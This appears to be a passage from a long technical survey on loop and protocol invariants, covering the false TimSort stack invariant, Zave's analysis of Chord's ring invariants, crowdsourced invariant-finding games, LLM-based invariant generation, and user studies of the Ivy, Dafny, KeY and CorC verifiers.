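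1. The last three runs are 25, 20 and 30. The first rule fails because 25 is less than 20 + 30.
2. As 25 is also less than 30, the program merges 25 with 20. The stack is now 120, 80, 45, 30.
3. The last three runs are 80, 45 and 30. Both rules hold, because 80 is more than 75 and 45 is more than 30, so the program stops merging.

But 120 is less than 80 + 45, which is 125. When the program last checked the run of 120, the run two places above it was 25. The merge turned that 25 into 45, and by then 120 was fourth from the top, a position the program doesn't check. Peters's induction didn't cover the case where a merge near the top makes an inequality further down false.

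Consecution fails here, as it did for the depot's first claim. But the depot could never reach its counterexample of 110 units, whereas TimSort can reach this one. A list that begins with runs of 120, 80, 25 and 20 produces the stack without any merging. The first rule is therefore false of the whole stack, and no strengthening could make it true. The second rule holds. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) proved that each run on the stack is longer than the next whenever the program finishes a round of merging.

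TimSort still sorts lists correctly when the first rule fails, but the stack can need more places than Java reserved, which crashes the program. De Gouw and colleagues worked out how to build lists that make the stack as tall as possible. A list of 67,108,864 items needed 41 places, one more than Java had reserved.

### Restoring the rule or enlarging the stack

Java's maintainers had already dealt with the same fault in August 2013. The bug report from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, was titled *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*. It identified the broken rule and included a program that made the sort crash. It suggested that TimSort also check the fourth run from the top. The alternative was to reserve more space, but the report warned that it would be hard to prove how much was enough.

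The maintainers reserved more space, raising the number of places in the stack from 19 to 24 for medium-sized lists and leaving it at 40 for the largest. Riggs (2013), who proposed the repair, could not find any explanation of the existing sizes. Bateman (2013), in *Please review fix for 8011944*, thought the larger stack looked right but asked whether other cases might remain, and they did.

In 2015, De Gouw and colleagues offered the maintainers the same two options, and preferred the second: increase the 40 places to 49, or check a fourth run. In their example, the corrected program detects that 120 is less than 80 + 45 and merges 45 with 30 to make 75. The first rule still fails, because 120 is less than 80 + 75, so the program merges 80 with 75 to make 155. It then merges 120 with 155, leaving a single run of 275.

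Python had reserved 85 places on the stack. Peters, in *Bad logic in timsort's merge_collapse*, gave the bug a low priority because no computer had enough memory to trigger it, but wanted to fix it anyway. Peterson (2015), in *fix merge_collapse to actually maintain the invariant it purports to*, added the missing check by replacing one line of code with two. Peters (2015) explained that enlarging the stack would have been absurd, because without the rule it is difficult to work out how large the stack must be, and the extra comparisons take almost no time. The maintainers of Android, the search library Apache Lucene and a Haskell version also restored the rule. Android's programmers wrote their own fix, and de Gouw and colleagues proved that it works too.

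Only Java's maintainers enlarged the stack again. In the email discussion, OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on arrays longer than 1073741824* (2015), one reviewer asked where the number 49 had come from and how anyone knew it was big enough. Riggs wrote that the change looked fine, but asked whether its author, Lev Priima, had considered restoring the rule. Priima later explained that a larger stack would almost certainly not slow the sort down, whereas changing the merging might.

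The question about 49 was a good one. The number came from a hand-written argument by de Gouw and colleagues, which depended on a lemma that two neighbouring runs can never both break the first rule. Auger and colleagues showed that this is false too. In their counterexample, the runs are 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27. After the program has added 26 and finished merging, the stack is 109, 83, 56, 26, and 109 is less than 83 + 56. The program then adds 2, which causes no merge, and 27, which makes it merge 26 with 2. This leaves 109, 83, 56, 28, 27. Now 83 is also too short, because 56 + 28 is 84. (Java would lengthen runs as short as these, but multiplying every length by 16 gives the same result.)

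Auger and colleagues then constructed a list that needs 50 places. They also proved that no list Java can hold needs more than 86, and thought this limit could be lowered only slightly. If the rule held, 39 would be enough. Carine Pivoteau, one of the group, reported the problem in 2018, and OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort* lists it as fixed in versions 11.0.1 and 12.

The researchers who exposed a false invariant had published a false lemma about it, which nobody had checked by machine. Their proof for the corrected program was unaffected, because KeY had checked it. That proof needed more than 500 lines of specification, partly because the obvious class invariant, that every run on the stack obeys both rules, doesn't hold at the end of every method. Adding a run can break the rules until the program has finished merging. The invariant they used applies the full rules only below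 the last four runs, and weaker conditions to those four. It was enough to prove that the program always finishes without crashing. They did not prove that it sorts the list correctly, although a reviewer who heard that somebody had "verified TimSort" might easily assume they had.

### Chord's ring

The first Chord paper, published in 2001, promised "simplicity, provable correctness, and provable performance" in its introduction. For several years it was the fourth most cited paper in computer science.

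Every computer in a Chord network, called a member, has a number. The members form a ring in numerical order, with the lowest number following the highest. Each member stores pointers to its predecessor and successor, the members just before and after it on the ring, and a short list of later members as backups for the successor. The network holds data under numbered keys, and each key belongs to the first member whose number is at least as high.

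Suppose computer 15 wants to join between members 10 and 20. It contacts any existing member, which looks up the right place, and 15 then takes 20 as its successor. No member points to 15 yet, so it is an appendage to the ring and not part of it. Computer 15 then notifies 20, which records 15 as its predecessor. Every member regularly asks its successor for the successor's predecessor, so 10 soon learns about 15 from 20 and adopts it as its successor, which puts 15 on the ring.

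A computer that fails stops responding, so if 15 fails, 10 eventually gets no reply from it and moves on to the next working member in its list. Other regular operations refresh the lists and remove pointers to failed predecessors. The protocol is correct if these repairs eventually correct every pointer once computers stop joining and failing. Otherwise, some members might never be able to reach others again.

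In 2002, a follow-up paper by some of Chord's designers listed properties they said were invariants. A decade later, Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, turned these into seven precise statements in *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord*. She tested them on a model of about 100 lines in Alloy, a language whose analysis tool tries every possibility up to a small size.

| Claimed invariant | Can Chord repair the damage if it fails? |
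|---|---|
| There is at least one ring | No |
| There is at most one ring | No |
| The ring is in numerical order | No |
| Every appendage leads to the ring | No |
| Every appendage is in numerical order | Yes |
| Every appendage meets the ring at the right place | Yes |
| If a member's list skips somebody, so does the list of the member before it | Yes |

None of the seven is true of the 2001 protocol. One is true of the 2002 version, in which a new member fills in its list of backups as soon as it joins, so its appendage stays connected to the ring. The count of seven depends on how one reads the 2002 paper, which is ambiguous in places. Zave split its statement about connections into three and left out another whose meaning was unclear. In *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy*, slides for a Princeton course, Zave (2010) counted six claimed invariants, none of which held.

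### How the ring splits in two

The claim that there is at most one ring has a counterexample for every even number of members. Zave illustrates it with two, but it is easier to follow with four. Suppose the members are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each has a list of two successors:

1. At the start, every list is correct. Member 10 lists 20 and 30, 20 lists 30 and 40, 30 lists 40 and 10, and 40 lists 10 and 20.
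2. Computers 15, 25, 35 and 45 join the ring. Each old member adopts the newcomer next to it as its first successor, so 10 now lists 15 and 30. The second entry should be 20, but 10 has not refreshed its list yet. The other old members' lists are out of date in the same way.
3. All four newcomers fail before any old member refreshes its list.
4. Each old member moves on to its second entry. Member 10 now points to 30 and 30 points to 10, while 20 points to 40 and 40 points to 20.

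The network has split into two rings, and the repairs can't reconnect them. When 10 queries 30 for its predecessor, 30 will never return 20, because 20 is no longer in contact with either of them. Yet each operation worked as its designers intended, and their assumption that failures never leave a member without a working successor held throughout. To find the flaw by reviewing the operations one at a time, somebody would have to notice that an out-of-date backup can become part of the ring before the next refresh corrects it.

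The Alloy tool could not find such a sequence unaided, because it could only search sequences of fewer than five events and a typical counterexample had about 20. Zave instead proposed an invariant for the whole network and used the tool to look for single events that broke it, called counterexamples to induction. If she thought the state before the event could never arise, she strengthened the invariant to exclude it. If she thought the state afterwards was harmless, she weakened the invariant to allow it. When this made no progress, she worked backwards by hand from the bad state until she had a full sequence of events from the start, which the tool could then check. Most of the work was deciding whether the system could really reach a given state, which took only a moment in the depot example.

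Some critics replied that the flaws were either so obvious that every programmer would fix them or too unlikely to matter. Four computers joining and then failing within moments is unlikely to cause trouble in a ring of thousands, where every member would have to have an out-of-date list at the time. Zave (2016) answers in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* that at least one published program still contained some of the original flaws, and that people had reported Chord systems to be unreliable. She doesn't show that the flaws caused this unreliability, and says that failures in such systems are hard to diagnose. David Wetherall, who wrote a public review of the 2012 paper, pointed out that working systems may have other ways to recover, such as restarting computers that have lost contact.

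### An invariant that works

In 2012, Zave had a version of Chord that she thought might be correct. She had combined parts of several Chord papers and fixed the remaining flaws she knew of. To prove the version correct, she needed an inductive invariant, which *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015) notes is typically a combination of weaker invariants. An obvious combination for Chord is the first four properties in the table, plus the requirements that no list repeats a member or includes its owner and that every list is in ring order.

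Even together, the six properties are not inductive. Suppose the ring is 3, 20, 31, 52, and member 45 is an appendage that points to 20, although it belongs between 31 and 52. Member 52 lists 3 and then 45 as its successors. All six properties hold in this state. If 3 then fails, 52 points to 45 instead, and 45 still points to 20. The ring becomes 52, 45, 20, 31, which is out of order.

The invariant that finally worked has only two parts. First, every member's list must include at least one working member. Second, if each list has r entries, there must be at least r + 1 principal members, which is Zave's term for members that no list skips. In the four-member example, 10 listed 15 and 30 after the newcomers had joined, skipping 20, so 20 was not principal.

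This second part prevents a list from going all the way round the ring. Take r = 2, so that there are at least three principal members, and suppose that some member x appears in its own list. Going from x through the list and back to x passes every other member, and the list can't skip a principal one, so at least two principal members must come between the two appearances of x. That requires at least four entries, but x followed by its list has only three, so x can't be in its own list. By similar arguments, Zave proves that the new invariant implies all six properties in the failed combination.

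This invariant also rules out both of the bad situations above. In the four-member example, each old member's list skips two others once the newcomers have joined. Together the lists skip all eight members, so there are no principal members. The ring with 45 as an appendage has none either. Most networks have lists of two to five entries, so three to six principal members are enough to protect a network of millions. A reviewer who received this invariant without the proof might well wonder how it helps keep the ring in one piece.

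Chord itself had to change too. When a member adopts a new successor in the corrected protocol, it immediately copies the successor's list. Member 10 would then list 15 and 20, and if 15 failed, it would move on to 20. The starting state was also wrong. The original protocol starts with one member, which can't provide three principal members, so initiation fails. Zave shows the resulting failure in a network that starts with only member 48. Members 62 and 37 join, and each fills both places in its list with 48. When 48 fails, they can't find each other.

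Zave's written proof shows that, in networks of any size, joining and repairing never turn a principal member into an ordinary one. To guard against mistakes in the proof, she also used Alloy to check every case with up to nine possible members and lists of up to three entries.

Failures are harder to deal with. The proof assumes that a failure never leaves another member without a working successor. When a principal member fails, the number of principal members drops, and the protocol does not stop it from dropping below r + 1. Zave answers that a large network has far more principal members than it needs, and that operators can monitor a small one until it has grown. This is reasonable, but it is a judgement about how often computers fail, and a reviewer would need to know the network to decide whether to accept it.

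An earlier proof needed the even stronger assumption that a few members never leave the network, which would be expensive to guarantee. Zave found the simpler invariant while trying to write a proof that people could follow, explaining why the properties Alloy had checked were true.

### Who had read the claims

The false rule about TimSort stood in Python for more than twelve years. Peters submitted the program on 26 July 2002, and Python's programmers accepted it five days later (Peters 2002, *Adaptive stable mergesort*). The first known report of the error reached Java's maintainers about eleven years later, but Python's programmers did not correct it until February 2015. By then, according to de Gouw and de Boer, billions of computers and phones used TimSort.

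Whoever adapted the program for Java copied the rule into the comments, including a guarantee that it holds for the whole stack whenever merging begins. We don't know how many of the programmers who read those comments tried to check them. The maintainers who handled the bug reports in 2013 and 2015 knew that the rule was false, and their reviewers asked the right questions, but they approved stack sizes that nobody had shown to be safe.

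Chord's claimed invariants had been in print for about eight years when Zave gave her lecture and ten when she published her paper. Their readers were mostly networking researchers. In 2011, the conference that had published the first Chord paper gave it an award for lasting influence. Several groups found faults in programs that implemented Chord but reported none in the protocol itself. Another group falsely assumed, when analysing Chord's performance, that every repair that changes a successor reduces the number of wrong successors by one. Yet another group published an invariant that software had inferred from a program that supposedly implemented Chord. If that invariant were true of Chord, no Chord network could have more than one member.

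We know about both cases because the claims were false, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts get invariants wrong. When researchers check a published invariant and find that it is true, they have much less to write about. They also choose what to check. De Gouw and de Boer picked TimSort because it was complicated and widely used, after they had verified two simpler sorting programs. Zave also proved that Chord is correct as long as no computer ever fails. Schmitt and Ulbrich (2017) later used KeY to prove that Java's other main sorting program works, but found that a loop invariant written in its source code is false (*Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*). To estimate how often expert review misses such errors, somebody would have to choose a sample of published invariants before knowing which were true, and then check them all.

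## Untrained players finding loop invariants in games

Pamela Zave needed years and a lot of expertise to find an invariant for Chord. Finding one for a short loop is a much smaller problem, and in the 2010s several teams turned it into a game for people who knew nothing about verification. They did this partly because verification experts are scarce and expensive, while almost anybody can play a puzzle game in a browser. A verifier checked the players' answers, so a bad guess could never make a false proof succeed.

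*Gamification of Loop-Invariant Discovery from Code* (Walter, Boskin and colleagues, 2019) describes early games that disguised a running program's data as plants, magic runes or cartoon monsters. StormBound, the game with the runes, was meant to help verify open-source software that much of the internet relies on. Aaron Tomb, a member of the team behind it, told MIRI, an AI safety institute, that players found some useful annotations but missed others that a complete proof needed (*Aaron Tomb on crowd-sourced formal verification*, 2014). The team planned to tell players more about what they were trying to prove.

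### Patterns in rows of numbers

Dimitar Bounov and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, showed players plain, undisguised numbers in InvGame, the game they presented in *Inferring Loop Invariants through Gamification* (2018). As UC San Diego's *PB Proof Games* explains, each row of numbers holds the values of a program's variables at one pass of a loop, and players look for patterns in the rows without knowing that there is a program. They type each pattern as a mathematical expression, and a solver, an automatic logic checker, checks which expressions are loop invariants. The players came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Bounov writes in *Toward Gamification and Crowdsourcing of Software Verification* that they needed only high-school algebra.

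Walter and colleagues, at Northeastern University, built a close copy of InvGame to compare with a game of their own. In one of its levels, the hidden program multiplies two natural numbers, n and m, by repeated addition. It starts with cnt = 0 and res = 0, and as long as cnt is less than m, it adds 1 to cnt and n to res. The goal is that res = n × m at the end. If n is 6 and m is 7, the player sees these rows, but neither the program nor the goal:

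| n | m | cnt | res |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 36 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 42 |

A player might notice that res is always n times cnt and type res = n × cnt. The game accepts an expression if it is true in every row, isn't true of all numbers whatsoever, and doesn't follow from expressions the player has already entered. This one passes. To be useful in a proof, it must also pass a check against the program itself, for every possible input:

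- Initiation holds, because 0 = n × 0.
- Consecution holds, because a pass turns res into res + n, and n × cnt + n is n × (cnt + 1).
- Sufficiency fails. The loop stops when cnt is at least m, and the expression still allows cnt = 8 and res = 48, although 6 × 7 is 42.

The expression cnt ≤ m completes the proof. It is true at the start because m can't be negative, and every pass preserves it because the program adds 1 to cnt only when cnt is less than m. When the loop stops, cnt is at least m and at most m, so it equals m and res = n × m.

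The two expressions can come from different players, since a verifier can combine them. Jha (2017), in *Synthesizing Loop Invariants Through a Multiplayer Game*, built on this idea with a version of the San Diego game in which players could see each other's expressions and earned extra points for a stronger one.

InvGame's players solved loops that the leading automatic tools of the time could not. This shows that people could complement the tools, but not that they were better at finding invariants in general. Walter and colleagues reused ten of the loops, but the tools had failed on all ten, so the comparison could not reveal loops that a tool could solve and players could not.

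### Useless answers that earned points

A player who sees only the rows can't tell which numbers are inputs. The expressions n = 6, m = 7 and cnt ≤ 7 are true in every row of the table, but false for other inputs. Players can easily confuse cnt ≤ 7 with cnt ≤ m, which the proof needs. Daikon makes the same kind of mistake when its tests are too similar.

True expressions can be useless too. In the Northeastern copy of InvGame, players could complete a level and earn $0.80 by entering six accepted expressions, even if these didn't prove the goal. A player could therefore enter cnt ≥ −5, then cnt ≥ −4, and so on up to cnt ≥ 0. Each is stronger than the one before, so none follows from the earlier ones and the game accepts them all. All six are inductive invariants, but the proof doesn't need any of them. Similarly, a plan reviewer shouldn't be impressed by a long list of proved invariants.

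### Showing players the code

Walter and colleagues suspected that hiding the program was a mistake. Their own game shows the code and the goal, and lets players choose inputs and see the resulting rows. If an expression is false in the current rows, the game marks those rows in red. If it is false only for other inputs, the game produces new rows in which it fails. A theorem prover tests the remaining expressions, and the game lists those the prover can prove inductive separately from those it can't yet prove.

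The game then shows the player what the invariant is still missing. Someone who has entered only res = n × cnt might see the state n = 2, m = 3, cnt = 5, res = 10. In this state the expression is true and the loop has finished, but res should be 6. The player can notice that cnt is greater than m and rule out this state by entering cnt ≤ m.

Players can also ask why an expression is on the unproved list. Suppose a player enters "if cnt is not less than m, then res = n × m". This is true at the start and end of every pass, and it implies the goal, but it isn't inductive. The state n = 6, m = 7, cnt = 6, res = 0 satisfies it because cnt is still less than m. After one more pass, cnt is 7 and res is 6 rather than 42, so the expression is false. The game shows both states as a counterexample to induction, and the player looks for another expression that rules out the first state. If the player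 then enters res = n × cnt and cnt ≤ m, the game can move the earlier expression to the proved list or remove it as redundant.

The researchers recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk, asked for programming experience, and randomly assigned each person to the game with code or to the copy of InvGame. Everyone got a tutorial video and up to six levels. A player who completed them all earned $6.80 including the basic payment, and the average session took 40 to 50 minutes. The results on the ten loops from InvGame were as follows:

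| Game | Solved by at least one player alone | Solved only by combining players' expressions | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvGame, original players | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Northeastern copy, code hidden | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Northeastern game, code shown | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The table is unfair to InvGame, because Walter and colleagues deliberately included all four loops that InvGame's players had failed to solve. They also added two levels of their own. Players who saw the code solved both, while those without it solved only the multiplication program, which was the tutorial. The only loop that players with the code failed to solve adds up a series of numbers, and only seven of them attempted it.

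Players who saw the code solved four levels that nobody in the other group solved alone. On the other eight levels, their average success rate was more than twice as high, but this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of seeing the code. The researchers analysed only people who had completed at least one level, which was 16.4% of those who agreed to play with code and 51.5% of those who agreed to play without it. Players with code had to prove the goal to complete a level, whereas players without it could complete one by entering six useless expressions. The analysis therefore excluded everyone who had proved nothing with the code, but kept some who had proved nothing without it. Because the share of people kept was about three times as large without code, the game with code could have produced fewer proofs per person who agreed to play, even with double the success rate among those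 analysed.

The four extra levels are harder to attribute to differences between the players. Players who saw the code reported more programming experience, perhaps because novices gave up. But when the researchers compared players with similar experience, the difference in success rates remained for all groups except novices. Seeing the code therefore seems to help people who can already read it. In informal trials, several undergraduates solved every level in under an hour.

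### What the players did not have to judge

A plan reviewer has to judge whether an invariant is inductive and whether the goal is right. Players of the games did neither, because the theorem prover checked whether an expression was inductive and the researchers chose the goal. Even players who saw the goal had no reason to question it, since every program in the game met its stated goal, so we don't know whether they would have noticed a goal that was wrong or too weak.

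Players could also be wrong most of the time and still succeed, because one good expression can complete a proof, while a hundred bad ones take only some effort from the player and a few seconds of computer time. A plan reviewer has much less room for error, since approving one bad specification can undo the benefit of rejecting many others. The success of these games is good evidence that ordinary programmers can spot useful relations between variables, especially when they see concrete states in which something goes wrong. It is much weaker evidence that they could safely approve an invariant without a verifier.

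Walter and colleagues suggested that AI agents could also play their game, because an agent that made mostly useless suggestions could still help if some were good.

### Machines take over the search

Automated tools solved simple loops first, and did so without language models. *Code2Inv*, a standard benchmark, has 132 short programs with one loop each, and most tools could solve only some of them. *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (2022) reports that a general search strategy that takes one page to describe solved every one in a few seconds. However, those programs use only linear arithmetic, so none needs an invariant that multiplies two variables, such as res = n × cnt.

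Early language models were less reliable. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, tested models from 2024 on 210 problems. At best, a model given instructions and worked examples found a correct invariant for 78% of them. The models were much worse at repairing failed invariants. They repaired at most 16%, even when told which condition had failed or given the values that broke it. Players of the Northeastern game also had to make this kind of repair.

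Newer systems do far better. *InvWeaver* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a verifier and found sufficient invariants for 68 of 70 programs with one loop, in an average of 25 seconds each, and for 72 of 82 programs with several loops. UAutomizer, an automatic tool that doesn't use a language model, solved 35 of the single-loop programs and 28 of the others. When a proof fails, InvWeaver calculates what the invariant still has to guarantee and gives this to the model. With this help, GPT-5.5 solved 140 of the 152 programs, compared with 110 when it was given only the conditions that had failed. The games used a different benchmark, so we can't compare these scores directly with the players', but there is no longer much reason to pay people to find invariants for short loops.

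People may still have to read the invariants that machines find, and these can look odd out of context. One of Wu and colleagues' examples is a program that sorts a list by taking each entry in turn and swapping it to the left until it is no smaller than the entry before it. Suppose the program is moving the 3 and has reached 2, 5, 3, 8. The invariant for this part of the program includes three clauses about order:

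- The entries before the moving one are in order.
- The moving entry and those after it, up to where it started, are in order.
- No entry before the moving one is larger than any of the entries it has already passed.

Earlier tools failed to find the last two. Without the third clause, the invariant is not inductive. For example, the list 2, 9, 3, 8, with the 3 still moving, satisfies the first two clauses, but the next swap produces 2, 3, 9, 8, where the entries from the 3 onwards are no longer in order. The program can never reach 2, 9, 3, 8, because it starts moving an entry only when all the entries before it are in order. Of the three clauses, only the third rules that state out.

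Wu and colleagues gave the system a specification for each program, much as the game designers had chosen the players' goals. The specification for this program requires the final list to be in order, and the invariant is strong enough to prove that it is. But the specification doesn't require the list to keep its original entries, so a program that replaced every entry with 0 would also satisfy it.

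## Verification tools and the people who use them

When a machine checks whether an invariant is inductive, people don't have to judge that themselves. But if the check fails, they still have to find out why and decide what to change. Players of the Northeastern game did this for very short loops and, unlike people who verify real systems, could rely on the program and the goal being right.

### Drawing the counterexample

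Padon, McMillan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Ivy* that automatic verification tools are hard to use mainly because users can't see why the tools fail. Their tool, Ivy, draws each counterexample to induction as a diagram. The user then strengthens or weakens the invariant, as Zave did for Chord, or corrects the model or the goal if the diagram shows a mistake in either.

Their main example is a protocol for choosing a leader among computers in a ring. Every computer has a different number and sends messages only to the next computer. It can send its own number at any time. A computer that receives another's number passes it on only if that number is higher than its own, and otherwise drops it. A computer that receives its own number becomes the leader, because the number has gone all the way round without meeting a higher one. The goal is never to have more than one leader.

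The goal is true but not inductive, and Ivy found three counterexamples on the way to a proof:

1. Computers 1 and 2 form a ring. Computer 1 is the leader, and the number 2 is waiting at computer 2. When computer 2 reads it, there are two leaders. But computer 1 could never have become the leader, because computer 2 would have dropped its number. The user adds a condition: no computer is the leader if another has a higher number.
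2. Neither computer is the leader, and the number 1 is waiting at computer 1. Reading it would make computer 1 the leader, which breaks the new condition. Again, computer 2 should have dropped the number. The user adds that a computer's own number is never waiting for it if another computer has a higher number.
3. The ring goes from 2 to 3 to 1 and back to 2, and the number 2 is waiting at computer 1. Computer 1 passes it on to computer 2, whose own number is now waiting for it although computer 3 has a higher one. But the number 2 could not have got past computer 3. The user adds that no number is waiting anywhere it could have reached only by passing a computer with a higher number.

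The goal and the three added conditions are inductive together. The conditions describe an election backwards, from the leader to the message that elected it, and then to the route that message took.

The hardest part is turning one diagram into a general condition. A condition that excluded only the first diagram would still allow countless similar states with more computers or other messages. The user therefore deletes whatever looks irrelevant, in this case the layout of the ring and the waiting messages. This leaves a leader with a lower number than some computer that isn't the leader. Ivy checks that no such state can occur within three steps of the start, then looks for more details to delete. It suggests deleting the fact that the higher-numbered computer isn't the leader, which gives the first condition.

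Such suggestions can be wrong. If the user had chosen a limit of two steps, Ivy would have suggested that a ring of two or more computers never has a leader. No run of two steps contradicts this, because even in a ring of two, an election takes three steps: computer 2 sends its number, computer 1 passes it on, and computer 2 reads it. Daikon makes false suggestions in the same way. But a finished Ivy proof can't contain a false condition, because the whole invariant has to pass the induction check.

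An odd suggestion can also reveal a mistake in the model. While working on a database protocol, Padon and colleagues noticed that a seemingly false condition held even in long runs. They had assumed too much, so their model excluded behavior that the real protocol allowed. In their first model of the leader election, they forgot to require that each computer have a different number. Before anyone looked for an invariant, Ivy searched all runs of up to four steps and found one in which two computers with the same number both became leaders.

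They report the effort for six protocols. The last column gives the number of elementary statements in the starting conditions and in the finished invariant.

| Protocol | What must never happen | Counterexamples to induction | Size at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | Two leaders | 3 | 3 → 12 |
| Lock server | Two clients both believe they hold the lock | 8 | 3 → 21 |
| Distributed lock | Two computers claim the lock for the same period | 12 | 3 → 26 |
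| Learning switch | Network switches forward data in a loop | 3 | 11 → 18 |
| Database transactions | A transaction reads unfinished changes | 7 | 11 → 35 |
| Chord | The ring becomes disconnected | 4 | 35 → 46 |

For Chord, the team started with an automatically generated invariant that was too weak. After four counterexamples, they had a proof for rings of any size. Zave had already checked the same version of Chord for rings of up to eight members.

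Verifying the lock server in Ivy took less than an hour. An earlier proof in Coq, where users write out most of the proof themselves, was about 500 lines long. The distributed lock took a few hours in Ivy, compared with a few days in Dafny. But the models were not identical, and the people using Ivy had designed it. Padon and colleagues describe these results as their initial experience, which doesn't show how well newcomers would recognise an impossible state or a false suggestion.

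Ivy restricts what users can write so that its check always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample to induction, which avoids one common source of confusion. The restricted language has no arithmetic, so the depot's owner couldn't enter a + b + t = 100 directly.

### What a failed proof can mean

Dafny and similar tools allow arithmetic, but this means that their provers sometimes fail on true statements. A failed proof then has four possible causes, and each needs a different repair:

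| Cause | Example at the depot | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The program is wrong | Delivering q units raises b but doesn't lower t, so the same units can arrive twice | Correct the program |
| The property is wrong | The owner claims that b ≤ 50 | Correct the claim |
| The invariant is too weak | a + b ≤ 100 by itself | Add the missing conditions |
| The prover gave up | The invariant is inductive, but showing this takes arithmetic the prover can't do | Give the prover a hint |

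*On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 14 people who had used Dafny in substantial projects, including cryptography, storage systems and cloud services. One experienced user put the problem this way: "Who's wrong, you or Dafny?"

One of the 14 described a method that takes a number x and a percentage, divides the percentage by 100, and multiplies x by the result. Its contract requires x to be non-negative and the percentage to be between 0 and 100, and guarantees a non-negative answer. Dafny reported that it couldn't prove this guarantee, but not why. An inexperienced colleague suspected the division and added an assertion that its result was between 0 and 1, which was true but didn't help. The proof succeeded once someone added the fact the prover was missing, that the product of two non-negative numbers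 is non-negative.

Few people would think to tell a computer this. The colleague's guess was reasonable, and the error message didn't show whether the problem was a gap in the prover's arithmetic or a fault in the method. Two professors among the participants said the real difficulty was working out what Dafny "knows" at each point in a proof, because the tool doesn't display it.

Experienced Dafny users debug proofs by experiment. They add assertions to see which ones Dafny can prove, and one participant recalled needing 50 at a single point. They also split a proof into cases to see which case fails, or tell Dafny to assume a fact without proof. If the rest of the proof then succeeds, they know they still have to prove that fact. These methods work, but the proof is incomplete if someone forgets to remove an assumption, and Mugnier and colleagues warn that working this way can make it hard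 to tell verified code from unverified code.

A proof that once succeeded can also fail later. Participants had seen proofs fail after a trivial change to the code, an update to Dafny or a move to another computer. One spent a month restructuring a project because of such problems. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a study based on 30 interviews, practitioners named proof maintenance as an obstacle too. So if a plan's proof fails after a small revision, a reviewer can't conclude that the revision made the plan unsafe.

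### Rewriting programs that were already correct

*Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification* (Runge, Thüm and colleagues, 2020) records what people do when they can't tell why a proof has failed. Ten students at TU Braunschweig in Germany, most with experience of programming in industry, had up to 30 minutes for each of two short programs. One finds the position of the largest number in a list, and the other divides one whole number by another without using the computer's division operation. The researchers supplied the preconditions and postconditions, and the students wrote the code and the loop invariants.

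Each student used KeY for one program and CorC for the other. With KeY, the verifier that exposed the fault in TimSort, students write a whole program and then try to verify it. With CorC, they build the program in small steps, and the tool uses KeY in the background to check each step separately.

The students verified only five of the 20 programs, although 12 had correct code. Six of the KeY programs were already correct when the students first ran the verifier, but none passed that run because the invariants were wrong or too weak.

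The researchers saved a copy each time a student ran the verifier, 347 in all, and these show many students trying to fix code that was already correct. Suppose a program that finds the largest number in a list has examined the first two entries of 4, 9, 2, 7. The invariant must state that the largest number found so far, 9, is at least as large as every entry before the third. One student's invariant never specified which entries the program had already examined. The student kept changing the invariant, but also rewrote the loop several times to go through the list backwards, then forwards again. Another correct program went through as many as ten rewrites, all of them correct.

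One student broke a correct program after misreading a failed proof. The student had forgotten to lower a counter inside the loop, and fixed this. But the invariant was also wrong, so the proof still failed. The student then moved the line that lowered the counter, which created a path through the loop on which the counter never changes. A planner or reviewer who made the same mistake could make a safe plan dangerous.

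CorC should make diagnosis easier, because it links each failure to a small piece of the program. Most of the students preferred it for finding and fixing mistakes, and they rewrote their code less often with it. They verified three programs with CorC and two with KeY. However, only four of the ten CorC programs had correct code, compared with eight of the KeY programs, and two students never finished theirs in CorC. The study is too small to show which method is better, but with both tools most students failed to write a strong enough invariant.

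In *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025) surveyed 31 users of Dafny and similar languages, 18 of whom had three years' experience or less. Twenty said they struggled to design a proof that the verifier would accept, and 15 struggled to complete one. Most did not report problems with finding or expressing loop invariants. When asked for other difficulties, respondents most often mentioned slow tools and poor error messages.

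These answers don't outweigh what Runge and colleagues observed. Oliveira and colleagues recruited people through a formal methods course, professional contacts, a mailing list and the list of Dafny's contributors, so they will have missed many who had given up. People can also report only the problems they have recognised, and a student who keeps reversing a correct loop because the invariant is too weak might well blame the loop or the tool.

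### Letting the tool write the annotations

A machine could spare users this work by writing the annotations. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that prompts language models for contracts and invariants, runs Dafny on them, and returns any errors to the models for another attempt. Seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny each did three tasks with the assistant and three without. They had to add the missing contracts, invariants and hints to short programs, such as one that sorts a list, and had at most 15 minutes per task and an hour overall.

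| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 85.7% | 42.1% |
| Average time | 6.2 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

The students should have done 21 tasks with the assistant and 21 without it. The success rate with the assistant matches 18 out of 21, but the rate without it matches 8 out of 19, so the researchers may have left out two tasks. If the students failed those two, the rate without the assistant would be 38%, which makes little difference to the comparison.

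The assistant helped students get programs verified, but completing a task didn't show that they understood the result. A task counted as completed when Dafny accepted the program, which a student could achieve without reading the annotations. Skipping the annotations is less worrying for a loop invariant, which Dafny checks, than for a contract, which might leave out something the user wanted.

### Changing the question until the answer is yes

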